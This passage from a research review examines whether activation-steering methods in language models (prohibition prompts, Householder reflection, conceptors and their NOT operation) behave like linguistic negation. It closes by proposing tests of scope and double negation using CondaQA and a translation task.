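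Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, included such a prompt. For example, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe an arctic environment and added either nothing, "Include white bear in the description", or "Do not mention white bear". They covered 17 concepts and trained probes to detect each one in the model's activations. The probes gave the highest scores when the prompt asked for the concept, somewhat lower scores when it prohibited the concept, and much lower scores when it didn't mention the concept.

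Prohibiting a concept leaves it much more active than not mentioning it does, but less active than asking for it does. The stronger effect, in which prohibition activates the concept more than a request, did not appear consistently. At the last token of the prompt, the increase over not mentioning the concept was largest in layers 1 to 4 and then shrank, so much of it may just come from the model reading the words. The increase didn't depend on the exact word, however, since prohibiting "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" also raised the scores.

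The effect on the text itself was small. The descriptions named the concept in 48.3% of cases when the prompt asked for it, 10.0% when the prompt didn't mention it and 0% when the prompt prohibited it. The researchers excluded outputs that broke the prohibition when analyzing the prohibited condition. If they did so here too, the exclusion guarantees the 0%. The remaining descriptions were slightly closer in meaning to the prohibited concept (by 0.012 on a similarity score) than those written without mention of it.

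Ramnauth and Scassellati point out that telling a model to avoid a word is different from negating a claim. "This is not dangerous" is a claim about danger and doesn't prohibit the word "dangerous". The experiments are still relevant to steering because adding a negation direction leaves the words of the prompt in place, so later layers can still process "amphibian" and promote "frog".

This can't be the whole explanation. "What is not the capital of Spain?" never mentions Madrid, yet models often still answer "Madrid". If mentions were the main cause, models should repeat the original answer more often when a supplied text contains it. Yoon and colleagues found mixed results. All eight models changed their answers less often on SynthWorlds, one of the benchmarks with supplied texts, than on the factual questions of PopQA. But on PhantomWiki, the other benchmark with supplied texts, five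 of the eight changed their answers more often than on PopQA. The benchmarks' questions also differ in other ways, so a proper test would ask the same question with and without the answer in the text.

### Reflecting an activation

If a constant vector is too simple, an experimenter could apply an operation whose effect depends on the activation, such as the reflection Pham and Nguyen (2024) use in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*. They train a linear probe without a constant term to separate activations on truthful answers from those on untruthful ones. The reflection reverses an activation's component along the probe's weight vector w.

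Adding a large vector can make an activation much longer than the model normally produces, and the model may then write nonsense. Reflecting the activation keeps its length the same. The full method treats h and its mirror image as two points on a circle around the origin, and uses a small network to predict how far to move h around it. The result can fall short of the mirror image or go past it.

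The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into false answers. Each question has one correct option. Inference-Time Intervention is an older method that adds a fixed vector to the outputs of selected attention heads.

| Model | No edit | Inference-Time Intervention | Full method | Without the predicted angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | 29.6% | 33.7% | 51.8% | 30.1% |
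| Llama 3-8B-Instruct | 36.4% | 39.9% | 52.3% | 35.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 54.3% | – | 55.0% | 53.8% |

The standard errors are about 2.5 points, so the method clearly helped the two Llama models, but the gain for Mistral could be chance. Removing the predicted angle took away the whole benefit, as the last column shows. If that version only reflects the activations, reflection alone contributes almost nothing.

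Geometry suggests a reason. If c is the cosine between h and w, the reflection turns h by an angle γ with

cos γ = 1 − 2c².

When c is 0.1, reversing the part of an activation along w turns the activation by only about 11 degrees. An activation has thousands of dimensions, so the part along w may well be small, and reversing it would then leave the activation almost unchanged.

The method also improved accuracy on tests of bias, ethics and toxicity. The largest gain, from 21.7% to 60.9% in Llama 2, was on a set of simple ethical questions. That set seems to contain only 23 questions, since all its scores are multiples of 1/23, and the gain in Llama 3 was a single extra correct answer.

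Pham and Nguyen didn't test linguistic negation, and their edit would have to change before anyone could use it to do so. It applies only to activations that the probe classifies as untruthful, so it can turn false into true but not the reverse, and applying it a second time should do nothing. Negation has to work in both directions, so reflecting every activation, however the probe classifies it, would be closer to what "not" does to a truth value.

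### Conceptors and their NOT

Postmus and Abreu replace the steering vector with a matrix called a conceptor. They collect n activations from prompts that demonstrate a task, put them in the rows of a matrix X, and compute

R = XᵀX/n and C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and the number a, called the aperture, controls how much C lets through. They then replace an activation h with a multiple of Ch. Along an axis where the collected activations have strength σ in R, the matrix multiplies h by

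s = σ / (σ + a⁻²).

When a = 1, an axis with σ = 9 keeps 90% of its value and one with σ = 0.25 keeps 20%. C is therefore a soft projection, which weakens the less important axes without deleting them.

Conceptors come with logical operations, including

NOT C = I − C.

This is the formula that Lewis uses to negate words, so negating the matrix twice gives back C.

Applying NOT C to an activation twice doesn't restore the activation, though. An axis that C multiplies by 0.9 has a factor of 0.1 under NOT C, so it shrinks to a tenth of its value the first time and a hundredth the second. The edit is

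(I − C)h = h − Ch,

which is a gate that removes whatever h has in common with the concept. So the rule for double negation holds for the matrices but not for what they do to a model. As an edit, NOT belongs with the fourth aim, since it reduces a concept without denying anything.

In their experiments, Postmus and Abreu only use NOT to define AND, which they use to combine tasks. Their closest test of negation is the antonym task, where a conceptor in GPT-J was right 52.14% of the time, compared with 20.54% for adding a vector and 31.20% for adding a better vector. But the conceptor comes from prompts that demonstrate antonyms, so it makes the model perform the task and doesn't itself turn "hot" into "cold".

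*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested NOT directly. The researchers built each conceptor from both sides of a topic, for example left-wing and right-wing sentences for politics. They gave Gemma 2-2B multiple-choice questions with four options: one matching two topics, one matching only the first, one matching only the second, and one neutral. The next table shows the average probability of some of these options before and after an edit that combines one topic with NOT the other.

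| Edit | Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights | Abortion only | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| | LGBTQ rights only | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment AND NOT politics | Sentiment only | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| | Neutral | 0.20 | 0.12 |

In the first pair, NOT reduced the unwanted topic. In the second, the "politics only" option stayed close to its original probability, and the gain for sentiment came from the neutral option. The researchers attribute the difference to how much the subspaces overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was about 0.50 for abortion and LGBTQ rights but only about 0.19 for politics and sentiment, so there was little politics to remove from sentiment. The table uses the best settings for each method, which probably overstates how well they all work.

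Because the conceptor for politics covers both left and right, applying NOT to it removes political content and doesn't turn a left-wing opinion into a right-wing one. "Not left-wing" would need a different matrix, and "the senator is not left-wing" would need the model to keep the topic and deny the claim.

Conceptors steered single concepts better than the study's two additive methods. On 500 new prompts, a conceptor for sentiment moved Gemma 2-2B's output in the intended direction 68% of the time, compared with 56% for each additive method. A version that blends the conceptor's output with the original activation also broke the text less often. Judged by a measure based on excessive length, it failed in 13% of settings, against 30% and 58% for the additive methods. A stronger version, which fully replaces the activation, failed in 38%. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues don't apply the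 method to sentences with "not" either, so we don't know whether it would negate a claim.

### Scope and double negation

None of the steering experiments described here tests scope or double negation, the two properties that best distinguish an operator from a marker. The longer sentences in the translation study come closest to testing scope, but Nguyen and colleagues supplied the scope themselves by editing only the main clause, so the direction didn't have to determine it.

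An existing dataset, CondaQA, could support a proper test of whether the negation direction carries scope as well as polarity. Tan and Blanco explain that it pairs each question with four versions of a passage: the original with a negation, a paraphrase, one in which the negation has a different scope, and one without it. An experimenter could add the negation direction to the version without a negation and see which of the others the model's answers then match. If the answers were the same wherever the experimenter added the direction, it would carry polarity but not scope.

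The translation experiment could test double negation with one more condition, in which the direction is added to sentences that are already negated. If the direction only marks a sentence as negative, the translation of "She is not at the store" should stay negative. If it makes the model negate the sentence, the translation should mean "She is at the store."
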